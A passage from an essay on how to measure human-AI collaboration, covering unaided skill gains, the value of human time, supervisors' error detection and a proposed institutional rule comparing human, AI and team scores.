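Some assistive metrics concern the person's own abilities. Kulveit and colleagues include learning, understanding and appropriate reliance on AI among the outcomes worth measuring, and suggest testing people on fresh problems without AI before and after they use it. With a control group, the gain in unaided skill is

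G = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the AI group's unaided scores before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's. No score in this formula comes from the AI, so a stronger model can't make the measure meaningless. Chess players still study with engines that they will never beat, and a good training program is one that improves their play when the engine is off. The trials of AI tutors described earlier show that the effect can go either way.

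However, learning matters only where somebody needs the skill. An accountant gains little from being able to add up a payroll by hand. The measure makes most sense for students, trainees and staff who have to take over when a system fails.

### Goals and responsibility

Chess is unusual because its rules set the goal. In most jobs, somebody has to say what they want. A system that knows nothing about a client could draft a legally sound will that leaves the house to the wrong daughter. Benchmark scores don't count this human contribution because a person writes the task before the AI begins, so an "AI alone" score usually still depends on some human time.

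Human time can therefore add a lot in the first five minutes and nothing in the next 25. A test will detect this only if participants have information that the AI needs and lacks, as the programmers would in the prize proposed earlier. Future systems may learn more from a client's records and need only a minute of her time to draft her will. A good assistive metric would count that as an improvement, since she gets the same will with less effort.

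The argument from responsibility is weaker. A law can make a person answerable for a decision she has no ability to improve, and then she is there mainly to take the blame. When the AI decides and a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how often she catches errors and whether she can stay attentive. Institutions could estimate her detection rate by planting mistakes in the AI's output, and use the threshold r / (c + r) to check whether her supervision still does more good than harm.

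### A rule meant to last ten years

The measures hold up differently once the AI alone outperforms the team.

| Measure | What happens to it | Use in a long-lasting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | Falls below zero | Publish it as a warning, but don't set a target |
| Marginal value of human time | Falls to zero after the person has supplied what only she knows | Use it to decide how much time to ask for |
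| Joint score and uplift | Can stay high | Reward them only where a person has to take part |
| Gain in unaided skill | Keeps its meaning | Require it for education and for staff who may have to take over |
| Mistakes caught and sound answers rejected | Keep their meaning while a person is responsible | Test whether supervision still helps |

A rule that demanded ten points of synergy would become impossible to meet for many tasks, or would push testers towards the few on which AI still fails. A safer rule would fix the procedure and let the results decide how much the person does:

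1. Each year, the institution tests people alone, the AI alone and the two together on new tasks drawn at random from the work, and publishes all three scores.
2. If the AI alone beats the team by at least five points two years running, the institution has to change how they work together, for example by giving them separate parts of the job.
3. If a new trial still finds the gap, the institution removes the human step or publishes its reason for keeping it.

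If the AI scores 90% and the team scores 85%, a study needs about 680 cases under each condition to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A poor result may come from the process rather than the people. The Swedish mammography trial, for instance, saved radiologists' time by changing how many of them read each image.

The third step allows for values that the score omits. A benefits agency might decide that claimants' right to a human decision justifies five extra mistakes in every 100 cases, but it would have to state that trade-off publicly and defend it to the people affected by the mistakes.
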